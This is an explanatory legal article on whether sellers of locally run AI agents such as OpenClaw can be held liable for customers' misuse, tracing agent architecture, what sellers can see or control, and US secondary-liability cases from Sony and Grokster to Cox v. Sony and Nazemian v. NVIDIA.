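# Liability of sellers of locally run AI agents for misuse by their users

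## What is a locally run AI agent, and what does its seller control after the sale?

A locally run AI agent is a program that uses a language model to carry out tasks on its owner's computer. It can read files, send messages, browse the web and run commands, often without the owner watching. A chatbot such as ChatGPT runs on its maker's servers, so the maker can read what customers ask for, block some requests and close accounts. A local agent runs wholly or partly on hardware that the buyer controls, so its seller may be able to do none of this and may never learn that a customer used the product to defraud someone or break into a network.

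A seller's liability for users' misuse of a locally run AI agent depends mostly on rules that courts and legislatures made for other products. Applying those rules requires some idea of what the agent consists of and which parts the seller can still control after the sale.

### The parts of an agent

The language model is one or more files of numbers called weights. Training sets these numbers, which determine what text the model produces from a given input. Some developers keep their weights on their own servers. Others publish them, and anyone can then download, run and alter these "open-weight" models. Alterations can remove the refusals that the developer trained into a model, and a model that rarely refuses is usually called "uncensored".

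A model's weights do nothing until a separate program, called a model server, loads them into memory and computes with them. The model server can run in a data centre or on a desktop computer.

Agent software makes a model useful for errands by passing it instructions, offering it tools and carrying out the actions that its output calls for. *Security, Privacy, and Ethical Risks in OpenClaw* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes three abilities that distinguish an agent from a text generator: planning (breaking a task into steps and revising them), memory (keeping information beyond a single exchange) and tool use. A tool is a function that the software can run, such as opening a web page, reading a file or sending an email.

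Users can extend an agent with skills, which the ADM+S Centre, an Australian research centre, describes as small packages of instructions, scripts and reference files for repeated tasks. Their uses range from tidying documents to trading on financial markets. Strangers write many of these skills, and the law firm Baker Botts noted in early 2026 that one central repository, ClawHub, already hosted thousands from its community.

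Suppose a user asks the agent, through a messaging app, to summarise recent conversations and draw up a to-do list. The agent software assembles a prompt from the request, standing instructions, relevant history and a list of available tools, and sends it to the model. The model outputs either an answer or a structured request to run a tool, in this case one that fetches messages. The software runs the tool, adds the result to the prompt and calls the model again, repeating this loop until the list is done. The model produces only text, which the software uses to carry out actions on the user's machine.

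### OpenClaw

The best-known local agent is OpenClaw, an open-source program by the Austrian programmer Peter Steinberger. It began in November 2025 as a weekend project called WhatsApp Relay. Steinberger wrote in the January 2026 renaming announcement that the project then became Clawd, a pun on Anthropic's model Claude, until Anthropic's lawyers asked for a change. It was called Moltbot for a few days before it took its present name. By then it had more than 100,000 stars (bookmarks by users) on the code-sharing site GitHub, and 2 million people had visited in one week. According to *Agents Unleashed*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, Mac Mini computers sold out as hobbyists looked for separate machines to run their agents around the clock.

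In February 2026 Steinberger joined OpenAI. Mijares Torres (2026), in *OpenAI hires OpenClaw AI agent developer Peter Steinberg*, reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised that the program would continue in a foundation with OpenAI's support. The foundation now exists and is an American non-profit. In its founding announcement, OpenClaw named OpenAI and the University of Michigan among its major donors and said that Steinberger still makes the decisions, especially the technical ones. The code is under the MIT licence, which lets anyone copy, change and sell it. The foundation gives the program away, so the commercial sellers are mostly other firms that build on it. Microsoft, for example, uses OpenClaw technology in its business agent Scout.

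Jin and colleagues divide OpenClaw's architecture into five components. A gateway connects the agent to channels such as WhatsApp, Telegram and Slack, and routes each incoming message to the right session. The runtime assembles prompts and manages the loop between model and tools. The tool layer and the skills sit below the runtime. Stored sessions keep transcripts and other state, so earlier exchanges can affect later ones. OpenClaw runs as a background process which, according to United Nations University's *The Lobster in the Machine*, activates at intervals and works while its owner sleeps.

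It is hard to say how many people use OpenClaw. The foundation's mid-2026 announcement reported 4.5 million "new claws" every week, without defining a claw. Huxiu's *OpenClaw 2.0发布难阻用户流失，龙虾之父困于浪潮* (2026), a Chinese business report, found that weekly downloads from npm, the main registry for software of this type, peaked at just over 1.5 million in mid-March and were back to their level before the craze by the end of August. It also found that new GitHub stars dropped from about 5,900 a day to about 800 a week, while a rival, Hermes Agent, was gaining nearly 9,000 a week. Registry downloads miss some routes of installation and count repeat installs, so neither source settles the number of users, though the fall in public interest is clearer.

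Version 2.0 of OpenClaw came out at the end of August 2026. It changed installation, memory, skills, security and much else, according to InfoQ's *OpenClaw 2.0 Releases with Simplified Setup and Collaborative Agents* (2026). Huxiu describes the easier set-up as the main gain, because the first version required command-line work that shut out most people without technical knowledge. A later release added full backups, among other additions (OpenClaw, *v2026.10.1*).

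### Three arrangements

The foundation's slogan, "Your agent, your machine, your rules," is true of the agent software but often not of the model. Agents on the market are set up in one of three ways, and the seller's position differs in each.

In a fully hosted agent, both the model and the agent software run on the provider's servers. The customer uses the agent in a browser or an app, and every request and action passes through those servers.

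In practice, "local" very often describes agent software that runs on the user's computer but relies on a hosted model. The program, its memory and its tools are on the computer, but each prompt goes to a company such as Anthropic or OpenAI, whose model sends back the next step. When a tool reads a document into the prompt, the host receives that text too. The host can therefore see much of what the agent does, but it cannot see what happens on the machine between calls, and it cannot withdraw a request to run a command once it has sent it.

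A fully local agent also keeps the model on the user's hardware, which requires an open-weight model and a powerful enough computer. Such computers used to be too expensive for most people. In early 2026, OpenClaw's *Local Models* recommended at least two top-specification Mac Studio computers or equivalent graphics hardware, at about $30,000 or more. According to the current version of *Local models*, OpenClaw can choose, download and start a suitable model itself, and the smallest set-up needs 8 GiB of memory, which an ordinary laptop has. Comparing these figures exaggerates the change, because the first is a recommendation for good results and the second is a bare minimum, but the entry price has clearly fallen. NVIDIA's *Install a local-first AI agent* recommends particular open-weight models even for consumer graphics cards with 12 to 16 GB of memory.

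The current OpenClaw guidance also warns that local models lack the safety filters that hosted providers apply. The warning mainly concerns attacks on the user, such as hidden instructions in a web page that hijack the agent, but the missing filters can also stop a user who means harm.

One installation can also switch between hosted and local models. OpenClaw's documentation gives sample settings that use a hosted model and fall back to a local one when the provider returns an error, and it also describes the reverse order. The switch can happen between turns of a conversation, so a model host may see only part of a task. A user who loses hosted access, perhaps because the provider withdrew it, may be able to continue with a downloaded model. A buyer can also run the agent software on a rented server, which gives the server company some power to intervene but gives the seller of the agent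 none.

### What the seller can still do

The table shows what each arrangement allows by default. In the middle column, the software's seller and the model's host may be different companies, and the host has most of the power.

| After the sale, can the seller... | Fully hosted agent | Local software, hosted model | Fully local agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| see requests? | Yes, all of them | The model's host sees prompts; the software's seller sees nothing unless the program reports back | No, unless the program reports back |
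| filter them? | Yes, on its own servers | The host can; the software's seller can only ship filters that run on the user's machine | Only with filters shipped in the product, which a skilled user may remove |
| update the product? | Yes, for everyone at once | The host can change the model at once; new software needs the user's machine to accept it | Only if the user's machine accepts the update |
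| revoke access? | Yes, by closing the account | The host can close the account, but the user may switch to another model | No, unless the product contains a licence check or similar lock |
| identify the customer? | Yes, from account and payment records | The host knows its account holder; the software's seller has at most a sales record | At most from a sales record |

A company that hosts a model can change what it costs to run an agent, even one it neither made nor sold. In 2026, Anthropic stopped letting users run OpenClaw on their Claude subscriptions, and those who switched to paying by use saw their costs double, according to Huxiu. Steinberger conceded that tuning the program so closely to Anthropic's models had been a mistake. The decision did not affect anyone running a downloaded model.

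OpenClaw's maker can see and control much less. According to OpenClaw's *Usage telemetry and update checks*, the program by default checks a server once a day for a newer version. The request gives the software version and the type of computer. It contains no prompts, file contents, model names or identifier for the user or machine, so the maker cannot link requests from one day to the next. The server can send back the latest version number and a short note, so the maker can warn everybody but cannot reach a particular user. The server also records an approximate location, down to the city, and keeps the records for three months, according to OpenClaw's notes on it. Users can share statistics about which features they have switched on, but this option is off by default. They can turn off the daily check, which also stops automatic updates. No update binds users, because the licence allows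 anyone to keep an old copy or publish an altered one.

A seller's lack of information about how its agent is used is largely a choice. OpenClaw's makers write that without identifiers they cannot analyse how many users stay, and that they accept this limitation. Another seller could require an account, check a licence each time the program starts, block the program from running without current updates, or have it send back usage reports. Each of these measures takes away some of the privacy and independence that buyers of local software pay for, and a determined user can defeat many of them, particularly where the source code is public.

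A firm can also take a middle position. For example, Anthropic's desktop application offers business customers a mode in which another company, such as Amazon or Google, hosts the model. According to Anthropic's *Telemetry and egress*, the application then sends conversations only to that host, and by default sends Anthropic a small amount of operational data, such as crash reports. Anthropic developed both the application and the model but has arranged not to see the conversations, which still pass through a host. A fully local agent may have no such host, and strangers may be using a model server that its owner has left open to the internet.

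### The legal vocabulary

If a customer uses a local agent to send thousands of fraudulent emails, the customer is directly liable for the fraud. If the law also holds the seller responsible for that fraud, the seller's liability is secondary, meaning that it depends on a wrong someone else committed. The seller can also be directly liable, but only for its own conduct, such as selling a device that a statute bans or a product with an unsafe design. One sale can give rise to both kinds of claim. The model's developer, a person who modified the model and the seller may all be different parties.

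Liability is civil when a victim or a public authority sues for compensation, a court order or a money penalty, and criminal when the state prosecutes and seeks punishment. Criminal cases require stronger proof, which in the United States means proof beyond a reasonable doubt. In most civil cases, the party suing only has to show that its factual claims are more likely true than not.

Many of the disputes depend on the seller's state of mind. Knowledge means awareness of a fact, and it matters which fact. Any seller of a popular agent knows that some buyers will misuse it, but far fewer know that a particular customer is running a particular fraud. Intent goes further and means that the seller acted in order to bring about the wrong. Courts can rarely observe a purpose, so they infer it from what the seller said, built and did. Some civil claims require neither knowledge nor intent. Negligence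 depends on whether the seller took reasonable care, and strict liability can attach to a defective product even if the seller was careful. The table above is relevant to knowledge because a seller that can read requests may acquire specific knowledge that the seller of a fully local agent never will.

In export control, "dual-use" describes goods with both civilian and military applications. Here, as in many arguments about AI agents, it has the looser meaning of any product with both lawful and unlawful uses. An agent that can manage a calendar can also manage a blackmail campaign, so practically every general-purpose agent is dual-use in this sense. No general "dual-use doctrine" protects sellers of AI agents or makes them liable, so the label does not by itself settle a seller's liability. The relevant rules come from copyright, criminal law, product liability, bans on particular tools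 and recent AI statutes, and they apply different tests to the same sale.

There is also no settled case law on sellers of local agents whose customers misuse them. A ruling on such a seller may exist but have gone unnoticed, since trial-court orders can attract little notice and these products have been in wide use for less than a year. Baker Botts's early 2026 briefing for organisations on OpenClaw covered security holes, staff policy and network monitoring, but not the maker's liability. For now, lawyers advising a seller have to reason from cases about older products.

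## When do lawful uses protect the seller of a tool that others misuse?

Under US copyright law, the seller of a product with substantial lawful uses is not liable merely because it knows some buyers will use the product to infringe. The Supreme Court borrowed this rule from patent law in 1984 in a case about video recorders. In March 2026 it applied the rule to an internet provider that had received more than 160,000 notices of piracy on its network. Because this is a copyright rule, it gives the seller of an agent no defence against claims by a person who lost money to a customer's fraud or a company whose network a customer broke into.

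### Staple articles in patent law

A patent gives its owner the exclusive right to make, use and sell an invention. In 1952 Congress wrote a rule for companies that don't build the invention themselves but sell parts to others who do. The rule is in section 271 of Title 35 of the U.S. Code, *Infringement of patent*. Subsection (b) makes anyone who actively induces infringement liable. Subsection (c) makes the seller of a component liable if the component is a material part of the invention, the seller knows that it is specially made or adapted for infringing use, and it is not a "staple article or commodity of commerce suitable for substantial noninfringing use".

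Suppose someone holds a patent on a coffee roaster with an unusual burner, and a manufacturer infringes it. A company that sells the manufacturer ordinary screws is not liable, even though the roaster needs them, but a company that sells it the burner, which fits no other machine, is liable if it knows what the burner is for.

Without the exception for staple articles, the owner of the roaster patent could control the trade in screws. A finding of contributory infringement in effect extends the patent to the disputed article, so courts have limited such findings to articles with no other commercial use. The Supreme Court had already reasoned this way in a 1912 patent case, warning that a stricter rule would "block the wheels of commerce".

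### Ben Hur and the Betamax

The seller lost the first copyright case of this kind in the Supreme Court. The Kalem company made a fifteen-minute film of scenes from the novel *Ben Hur* without permission and sold copies to middlemen, who supplied theatres. Kalem argued that buyers could use the film innocently, for private amusement (Ochoa, 2026, *U.S. Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Liability in Copyright Law*). The appeal court replied that this meant only that the publishers had to prove Kalem promoted the infringing use, and Kalem's advertisements to theatre owners proved it.

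In 1911 the U.S. Supreme Court agreed. Justice Holmes accepted that a liquor seller does not become an accomplice through "mere indifferent supposition or knowledge" that the buyer plans to break the law. But Kalem had made its films for the infringing use and advertised them for it. Courts still rely on Holmes's distinction between knowing that buyers will misuse a product and promoting that misuse.

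The defence dates from the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Sony Corp. v. Universal City Studios, Inc.* (1984). Universal and Disney sued Sony for damages and an order against further sales of the Betamax, an early home video recorder, because owners were taping their films from television. No evidence suggested that Sony had encouraged infringement, and its instruction booklet warned that taping copyrighted programmes might be illegal. The studios' case therefore rested on Sony having sold the recorders with "constructive" knowledge that buyers might use them to infringe, meaning knowledge the law attributes to someone who had good reason to know.

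The Court held, by five votes to four, that this was not enough. Justice Stevens borrowed the staple-article rule from patent law. He wrote that selling copying equipment is not contributory infringement if people widely use the equipment for legitimate purposes. He then set a lower standard, under which the product "need merely be capable of substantial noninfringing uses".

The Betamax had two such uses, time-shifting with and without the copyright owner's permission. Time-shifting was the Court's term for recording a programme to watch it once later, which is mostly how people used the machine. Many broadcasters did not mind. Representatives of the professional baseball, football, basketball and hockey leagues testified that they had no objection, and sports made up 7.3% of Betamax recording in Sony's own survey. A public television station in Los Angeles published a guide to which of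 its programmes viewers could tape. Universal and Disney together owned well below 10% of television programming, so an order in their favour would have overridden the wishes of copyright owners who allowed taping. The Court also held that time-shifting without permission was fair use, an exception that allows some unlicensed copying, so most of what people did with the machine was lawful.

According to Ochoa, the justices first voted five to four against Sony, and the result changed because Justice O'Connor had second thoughts.

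Stevens also noted that Sony's only contact with Betamax users came at the moment of sale. The seller of a fully local agent is in much the same position if it requires no account and collects no usage reports. That makes the comparison with *Sony* close, and the seller hardly needs to rely on the later cases.

### How much lawful use is enough?

Stevens declined to say how much noninfringing use counts as substantial. Six justices took up the question in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Metro-Goldwyn-Mayer Studios Inc. v. Grokster, Ltd.* (2005) and split evenly. Grokster and StreamCast gave away file-sharing programs that people used mostly to copy music and films. All nine justices agreed that both companies could be liable for encouraging infringement, so the main opinion did not need to decide whether lawful uses would otherwise have protected them.

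An expert hired by the film studios found that 75% of the files available through Grokster were copyrighted works that the plaintiffs owned or controlled, and that another 15% were probably copyrighted. He lacked the information to draw a conclusion about the remaining 10%.

Justice Breyer, joined by Justices Stevens and O'Connor, thought the apparently lawful 10% was enough for Grokster to pass. He compared it with the Betamax, where by his reckoning about 9% of recordings were of programmes whose owners had agreed to taping. He stressed the word "capable", writing that 10% might be too small if it could never grow, but was adequate if lawful uses had a reasonable prospect of expanding. He expected them to expand, and pointed to people exchanging research data, public-domain films, free software and BBC archive material. On his reading, a product loses protection only if people will use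 it almost exclusively to infringe. The lawful uses must still be plausible, so a device that unscrambles pay television does not qualify just because someone can imagine an innocent use for it.

Breyer reasoned that judges are poorly placed to predict how a technology will develop, and that inventors need to know before they sell a product whether they could be liable for its misuse. Copyright law lets courts award statutory damages without proof of loss. At the time these ran from $750 to $30,000 for each infringed work, so an inventor who misjudged a vague test could be ruined.

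Justice Ginsburg, joined by Chief Justice Rehnquist and Justice Kennedy, found no "near-exclusivity" test in *Sony* and considered Grokster's evidence weak. The companies relied on sworn statements, many of them anecdotal or second-hand. One witness who had welcomed the sharing of his films through Grokster later testified, "I have no understanding of Grokster." Ginsburg reasoned that even millions of lawful copies can be a trivial part of the traffic on a network that carries billions of files. She also distinguished the uses of Grokster's program from the uses of file-sharing technology in general, which was not at issue in the case. In her view, the lower courts needed better evidence that substantial lawful uses of these particular products were likely to develop.

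Breyer's comparison of 9% with 10% is weaker than it looks. The 9% in *Sony* was a share of the recordings people had made, whereas the 10% in *Grokster* was a share of the files available, and the main opinion noted that the evidence revealed little about which files users actually downloaded. The 9% also left out unauthorised time-shifting, which the Court had found to be fair use, so the total lawful share in *Sony* was far higher. Breyer answered that the authorised recordings would have been enough by themselves. That is a fair reading of Stevens's opinion, and Stevens joined him, but it is not a holding that one lawful use in ten protects a seller.

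### Cox v. Sony

Cox Communications provides internet access to about 6 million subscribers. Record companies led by Sony Music hired MarkMonitor to trace people sharing songs illegally. Over roughly two years, MarkMonitor sent Cox 163,148 notices, each identifying an internet connection that someone had used to infringe copyright.

Cox responded to the notices with warnings, then temporary suspensions, then possible termination after the thirteenth notice. In that period it terminated only 32 subscribers for infringement, but hundreds of thousands for not paying their bills. Cox argued that its warnings and suspensions had ended 98% of the infringement identified to it. A jury found Cox responsible for the infringement of 10,017 works and awarded the record companies $1 billion. The appeal court set aside the damages but upheld contributory liability, because Cox had kept supplying a service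 to customers it knew would infringe.

On 25 March 2026 all nine justices voted to reverse. Justice Thomas wrote for seven of them in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Cox Communications, Inc., et al. v. Sony Music Entertainment et al* (2026). He held that a provider is contributorily liable only if it intended people to use its service to infringe, and that a copyright owner can prove this intent in only two ways:

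- The provider induced the infringement, which means that it actively encouraged it through specific acts.
- The provider tailored its service to infringement, which means that the service has no substantial or commercially significant noninfringing use.

Cox had discouraged infringement, however half-heartedly, and people use internet access for many lawful purposes. Knowing about infringement and doing too little to stop it did not satisfy either test. Thomas stressed that the Copyright Act does not mention liability for other people's infringement, and he was unwilling to extend it beyond the Court's own earlier decisions. Ochoa explains that appeal courts had also, for more than fifty years, held defendants liable for knowingly and materially contributing to infringement. The majority dropped that test without discussing the cases that had applied it.

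Justice Sotomayor, joined by Justice Jackson, agreed that Cox should win but disagreed that only two routes to liability exist. The Court had written in *Grokster* that *Sony* was never meant to exclude other fault-based rules from the common law (law made by judges' decisions). Sotomayor would therefore have asked whether Cox aided and abetted its subscribers. In her view, Cox would still have won because a notice identified a connection but not the person using it. Several people may share a household connection, and a regional provider that buys access from Cox may serve thousands, so Cox did not know whom it was helping.

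Sotomayor wrote that, under the majority's rule, a company could safely sell an internet connection to a customer who says his last provider cut him off after years of piracy. She also argued that the decision left the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998 without a purpose. The Act protects internet providers from liability if they have a policy of terminating the accounts of repeat infringers, and providers don't need that protection if they face no liability anyway. Thomas replied that the Act creates defences and does not make anyone liable.

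In *Getting Online Copyright Right*, Cotropia and Gibson (2026), who filed their own brief in *Cox*, argue that the majority mischaracterised precedent and mangled the ordinary meaning of "intent". They still consider it a good decision on balance, because it replaced a confused body of lower-court law with a standard that courts can apply. They accept Sotomayor's example of the self-declared pirate, but answer that the power company, the telephone company and the shop selling network cables could all serve the same man. They argue that a rule making sellers responsible for what customers tell them would be impossible to administer.

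Sotomayor reads the precedents more accurately than the majority does. *Grokster* did leave other theories open, and even the majority's academic defenders do not claim that it read the earlier cases accurately. The comparison with the power company is also a little too simple. It would be absurd to cut off a household's electricity because someone there copies music, but not to refuse a specialised tool to someone who has just announced an unlawful plan. Still, the majority's test is the law, and it is unusually favourable to sellers.

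*Cox* did not change how much lawful use a product needs to protect its seller. Thomas took his definition of a tailored service from Ginsburg's concurrence but did not discuss her view of the evidence, which is stricter than Breyer's. Internet access would satisfy either approach. Sotomayor described the tailored category as products "good for nothing else", which is closer to Breyer's view.

The decision also extended a rule about products to a service. Ochoa objects that Sony had no further dealings with Betamax buyers, while an internet provider has a continuing relationship with its customers and can end it when it learns that a particular customer infringes. Among sellers of agents, the extension mainly benefits companies that run hosted agents or models, because they are likely to learn what an individual customer is doing. Their protection is less secure than the opinion suggests.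 Within a week of the decision, a trial court allowed claims to proceed against Twitter, which had allegedly ignored notices about specific photographs, and Cotropia and Gibson consider the liability of hosting platforms that receive such notices unsettled.

### The first AI cases after Cox

The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Limits Secondary Copyright Liability for Internet Service Providers* (2026) predicted that *Cox* would make it harder to sue AI companies over what their users do. It also pointed out that Congress could change the result by writing its own standard into the Copyright Act, as it did for patents.

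The prediction soon came true in the litigation over ChatGPT. The New York Times and the Daily News had claimed that OpenAI and Microsoft materially contributed to infringement by people who used their products. *Cox* had ruled out this kind of claim, and the newspapers agreed to drop it. *Judge Stein denies News Plaintiffs leave to add new contributory infringement claim*, a post on the AI copyright blog ChatGPT Is Eating the World, quotes the resulting orders. Judge Stein dismissed the claims with prejudice, so the newspapers cannot bring them again, and refused to let them add new contributory theories against Microsoft because they had not shown good cause. The publisher Ziff Davis abandoned a similar claim, but the part about newer models, including GPT-5, ended without prejudice, so Ziff Davis could bring it again.

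The judge never had to decide how *Cox* applies to a chatbot because the plaintiffs conceded the point. The concession is only evidence of how experienced copyright lawyers read the decision. It also concerned only users' conduct. Claims that an AI company itself copied protected works do not depend on secondary liability.

A group of authors got around the obstacle in *Nazemian v. NVIDIA*. Companies use NVIDIA's toolkit, the NeMo Megatron Framework, to build language models. The authors alleged that it came with scripts (small automated programs) that downloaded a dataset called The Pile and prepared it for training. The Pile allegedly contained about 196,640 books copied from a pirate site, including the authors' own. Bloomberg Law's *Nvidia Fails to Escape Authors' AI Class Action Copyright Claims* (2026) reported that Judge Jon Tigar let the main claims go ahead in early May, six weeks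 after *Cox*.

NVIDIA compared its toolkit with Cox's internet service, saying that both are general-purpose and have plenty of lawful uses. In its brief, NVIDIA (2026) described downloading The Pile as an optional configuration that worked only if a user chose to modify the script.

Judge Tigar looked at the scripts instead of the toolkit. According to Loeb & Loeb's summary of the order, *Nazemian v. NVIDIA Corporation* (2026), the authors suing NVIDIA alleged that the scripts served no purpose except to speed up infringement, and this was enough for a claim that NVIDIA supplied something tailored to infringement. The claim that NVIDIA induced infringement also survived.

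The ruling came on a motion to dismiss, when a judge must assume that the plaintiffs' factual allegations are true. Frankfurt Kurnit (2026), a law firm, stresses that the authors have yet to prove what the scripts were for or that The Pile contained their works. The scripts' purpose may be hard to prove, because a script that fetches the whole dataset also fetches a good deal that the authors do not own, and NVIDIA maintains that it trained one of its models on portions other than the books. A finding that customers' copying for training was fair use would help NVIDIA further, just as the fair-use finding on time-shifting helped Sony. According to ChatGPT Is Eating the World, the judge has let the authors add a claim that NVIDIA itself distributed copies, and the hearing on whether the case can proceed as a class action is set for 26 August 2027.

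### Judging an agent by its parts

An agent is easy to divide into parts, as the authors did with NVIDIA's toolkit, because its software, tools, skills and model often come from different suppliers. Whether lawful uses protect the seller therefore depends heavily on which part a court compares with the Betamax.

The owner of a general-purpose agent with a web browser and the ability to save files might tell it to find and download pirated novels. If the agent does so, the seller is protected unless it encouraged this use, because the browser, the file tool and the agent as a whole all have many lawful uses. On these facts, *Sony* and *Cox* lead to the same answer, whether the agent is local or hosted.

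Suppose the seller includes a skill that searches one pirate library and downloads whatever book the user names. Following *Nazemian*, a publisher would sue over that skill alone. Hundreds of harmless skills in the same package would not help the seller. Leaving this one switched off by default probably would not help either, because NVIDIA's argument about an optional configuration did not get the claim dismissed. The seller would have a better defense if the skill could search any online library and people also used it for out-of-copyright books, because the skill itself would then have a substantial noninfringing use.

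The result changes if a stranger wrote the skill and the user installed it. The seller then supplied only a general way to add skills, which is as versatile as the agent itself, and the skill's author is the more natural defendant. A seller that also runs the repository where users find such skills is partly a hosting platform, and *Cox* left the legal position of such platforms unclear.

If a plaintiff may choose which component a court judges, they can usually find a few lines of code with only one function, because software divides into ever smaller parts. The defence protects very little if the line that contains a pirate site's address counts as a product. But if courts looked only at the complete package, a seller could make anything lawful by bundling it with a calendar. In patent law, section 271(c) applies to a "component", so the burner for the patented roaster does not become a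 staple article because its seller packs it in a box with screws. A sensible limit would be to judge separately only what the seller made and supplied as a distinct piece with its own function, which describes most skills. No appeal court has yet reviewed this part of Judge Tigar's reasoning, so sellers should treat it as a warning and not as settled law.

An uncensored model is harder to classify than a skill. Both are distinct components, but the model is general-purpose. Removing its refusals leaves its other abilities largely intact, so it can still summarise reports, write programs and translate letters. It is about as versatile as the original model, so a copyright owner would struggle to show that it has no substantial noninfringing use.

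That owner might instead challenge the alteration, especially if the seller supplies it as a separate file or script for buyers to apply to a model they already have. The alteration makes the model answer requests that it used to refuse. If the original model refused many kinds of requests, the alteration has equally varied uses, many of them unrelated to copyright. An alteration that removed only the model's refusals to reproduce song lyrics or novels would be much closer to NVIDIA's scripts. Even then, the seller could point to short quotations, works in the public domain and other text that a model may refuse to reproduce even though the law doesn't require it to.

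The seller of a model trained to recite a particular series of novels would be in a worse position still, because it supplies the protected work along with the means of copying it, as Kalem did with *Ben Hur*. Stevens distinguished Sony from Kalem on this ground, because Betamax owners got their programmes from the broadcasters, not from Sony.

### The lawful uses of uncensored models

Defenders of uncensored local models usually mention security testing, reverse engineering, fiction and private work. All are real uses, but some support the defence more strongly than others.

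Security testing is the best example of a lawful use that depends directly on the model not refusing. Companies hire specialists to attack their own systems, and these specialists need working attack code and convincing fake emails, just as criminals do. A model cannot check whether a user has the company's permission, so one that refuses criminals will also refuse some legitimate testers.

Reverse engineering means working out how a finished program operates without access to its source code. Analysts do this to malicious software, and companies do it to old programs whose makers have disappeared. A cautious model may refuse to help because the same skills can defeat copy protection. Reverse engineering is a complicated example of a lawful use in a copyright case because it often involves copying the program under study. US courts have treated some of this copying as fair use, particularly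 when the aim was to make other software compatible, but a customer who uses the results to sell a clone of a commercial product has a weaker claim to fair use.

Novelists write about murder, abuse and terrorism, so a model that refuses these subjects is of limited use to them. Almost all such writing is legal. But lawful and infringing uses are hardest to separate in fiction, because a request for a violent original story is very similar to a request for an unauthorised sequel to a bestseller.

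Private work, such as summarising medical records or legal papers, is mainly a reason to want a *local* model. It is a weaker reason to want an *uncensored* one, though a lawyer preparing an abuse case may well run into refusals. This difference matters more if a court judges the alteration alone than if it judges the whole model, because a product's lawful uses count even when they do not rely on the disputed feature.

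There is much less evidence of what people do with these models than of what the models can do. In *Sony*, both sides surveyed several hundred Betamax owners. There seems to be no comparable survey of people who run uncensored models, and download counts do not show what anybody typed. A seller that collects no prompts has no records to prove that most of its customers behave lawfully. It could commission a survey, as Sony did, though people who use a model for piracy may not admit it.

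Under Breyer's approach the gap would hardly matter, because plausible lawful uses with room to grow are enough. A seller that offered only testimonials from enthusiasts would have more trouble under Ginsburg's approach, and she would also look for evidence about the seller's own model rather than language models in general. Even so, a general-purpose uncensored model should satisfy either of them in a copyright case. Most requests to language models do not involve copying protected work, and removing a model's refusals does not change that.

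The legal term, however, is "noninfringing", which is narrower than "lawful". A user who has a model write blackmail letters commits a crime but infringes no copyright, so on a literal reading of the test those letters would count in the seller's favour. A judge would probably resist that reading, and could cite Stevens's phrase "legitimate, unobjectionable purposes". Either way, a model that people used mainly for crime could still pass the copyright test, so passing it is little guide to the seller's risk under other laws.

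### Trademark law has a different test

Trademark law, a neighbouring field, has not adopted the rule. Under the Supreme Court's standard, from a 1982 case about imitation drugs, a manufacturer is responsible if it continues to supply someone it knows, or has reason to know, is infringing a trademark. Stevens expressly declined to use that standard in *Sony*, on the ground that copyright is related to patents and not to trademarks. Ochoa points out that the trademark standard is almost identical to the test that the Court rejected for copyright in *Cox*. It remains in force alongside the copyright standard for now, but he expects defendants in trademark cases to argue that it should be rejected too. Cotropia and Gibson also think that *Cox* may create uncertainty across intellectual property law.

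Suppose a handbag maker writes to the seller of an agent, naming a customer who uses it to run a shop full of counterfeits, and a publisher writes about the same customer's pirated e-books. The seller does nothing. Under *Cox*, the publisher's letter does not make the seller liable, because knowledge alone does not prove inducement or tailoring. The handbag maker has a much better case if the seller keeps supplying the customer, for example through a paid subscription. If the seller instead delivered a fully local agent in a single sale before either letter arrived, it may have nothing left to withhold, and the handbag maker's case would depend on whether software updates count as continued supply.

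## When do design and marketing show that a seller meant to promote misuse?

If a product has lawful uses, a court cannot infer bad intent from its sale alone. But the Supreme Court held in *Grokster* that lawful uses do not protect a seller whose own words or conduct show that it wanted customers to infringe copyright. The two companies in that case were in much the same position as the seller of a fully local agent, because they supplied a program that people ran on their own computers and could not see what anyone did with it.

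### The evidence against Grokster and StreamCast

The companies' file-sharing programs let users copy files directly from one another's computers, without a central server. The appeal court had ruled for the companies because the programs had substantial lawful uses and because, without a server, neither company could learn of a particular infringement in time to act. The U.S. Supreme Court unanimously disagreed, holding that *Sony* only stops courts from presuming intent from a product's design or distribution, and that the appeal court had wrongly treated it as a defence against every theory of liability.

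There was plenty of direct evidence of intent, much of it about StreamCast's efforts to attract Napster's users. Copyright owners had sued Napster, an earlier service, and according to evidence in that case, 87% of the files on it were copyrighted. StreamCast gave away a Napster-compatible program to collect users' email addresses, then promoted its own program, Morpheus, to them. One executive wrote that if Napster closed its free service or a court shut it down, StreamCast would be "positioned to capture the flood of their 32 million users". In a draft advertisement, StreamCast warned of Napster's coming fees and possible closure and asked, "What will you do to get around it?" Its chief technology officer said the goal was "to get in trouble with the law and get sued", because a lawsuit would bring publicity.

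There was less evidence against Grokster. The company apparently derived its name from Napster's, and it put codes on its website so that people who searched for "Napster" would find the site. It also sent users a newsletter promoting access to popular copyrighted music. Both companies helped customers who emailed to ask about playing copyrighted films they had downloaded, though Grokster's founder said he often did not read these emails in full.

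Justice Souter, writing for the Court, gave particular weight to the companies' pursuit of Napster's users. He added that neither company had tried to develop a filter. StreamCast had refused another firm's help with monitoring infringement, and had blocked organisations that it suspected of monitoring its network. Souter also considered that the companies' free programs displayed advertisements during use, so revenue grew with use, and most of the use was infringing.

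The Court held that a company is liable for its users' infringement if it distributes a product "with the object of promoting its use to infringe copyright" and shows that object through clear expression or other affirmative steps. Knowing that people infringe is not enough, and neither is offering ordinary services such as technical support and updates. The Court called the companies' unlawful objective "unmistakable" but sent the case back without finding them liable.

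The companies had objected that the lower courts considered only the current versions of their programs, not how they had promoted earlier ones. The Court answered that encouraging infringement and distributing a tool intended for it are both culpable acts. A seller that launches an agent with reckless advertising may therefore remain liable if it removes the advertising from its website but keeps shipping the product.

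### What a missing filter proves

Souter treated the lack of filters as evidence of intent. But under footnote 12 of his opinion, a court cannot hold a seller liable merely for failing to prevent infringement if the product has substantial lawful uses and there is no other evidence of intent. Otherwise every maker of copying equipment would need a filter, and *Sony* would give them little protection.

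The lack of a filter reveals little by itself about a seller's purpose, because sellers leave out filters for many reasons. Filters cost money and block some lawful uses, and users can often remove them from local software. But once the seller's emails show that it pursued people who want to infringe, the innocent explanations become less likely, and the missing filter strengthens the case against the seller. Souter treated the advertising revenue in the same way. The revenue alone would not have justified an inference of unlawful intent, since many honest businesses earn more when people use their products more.

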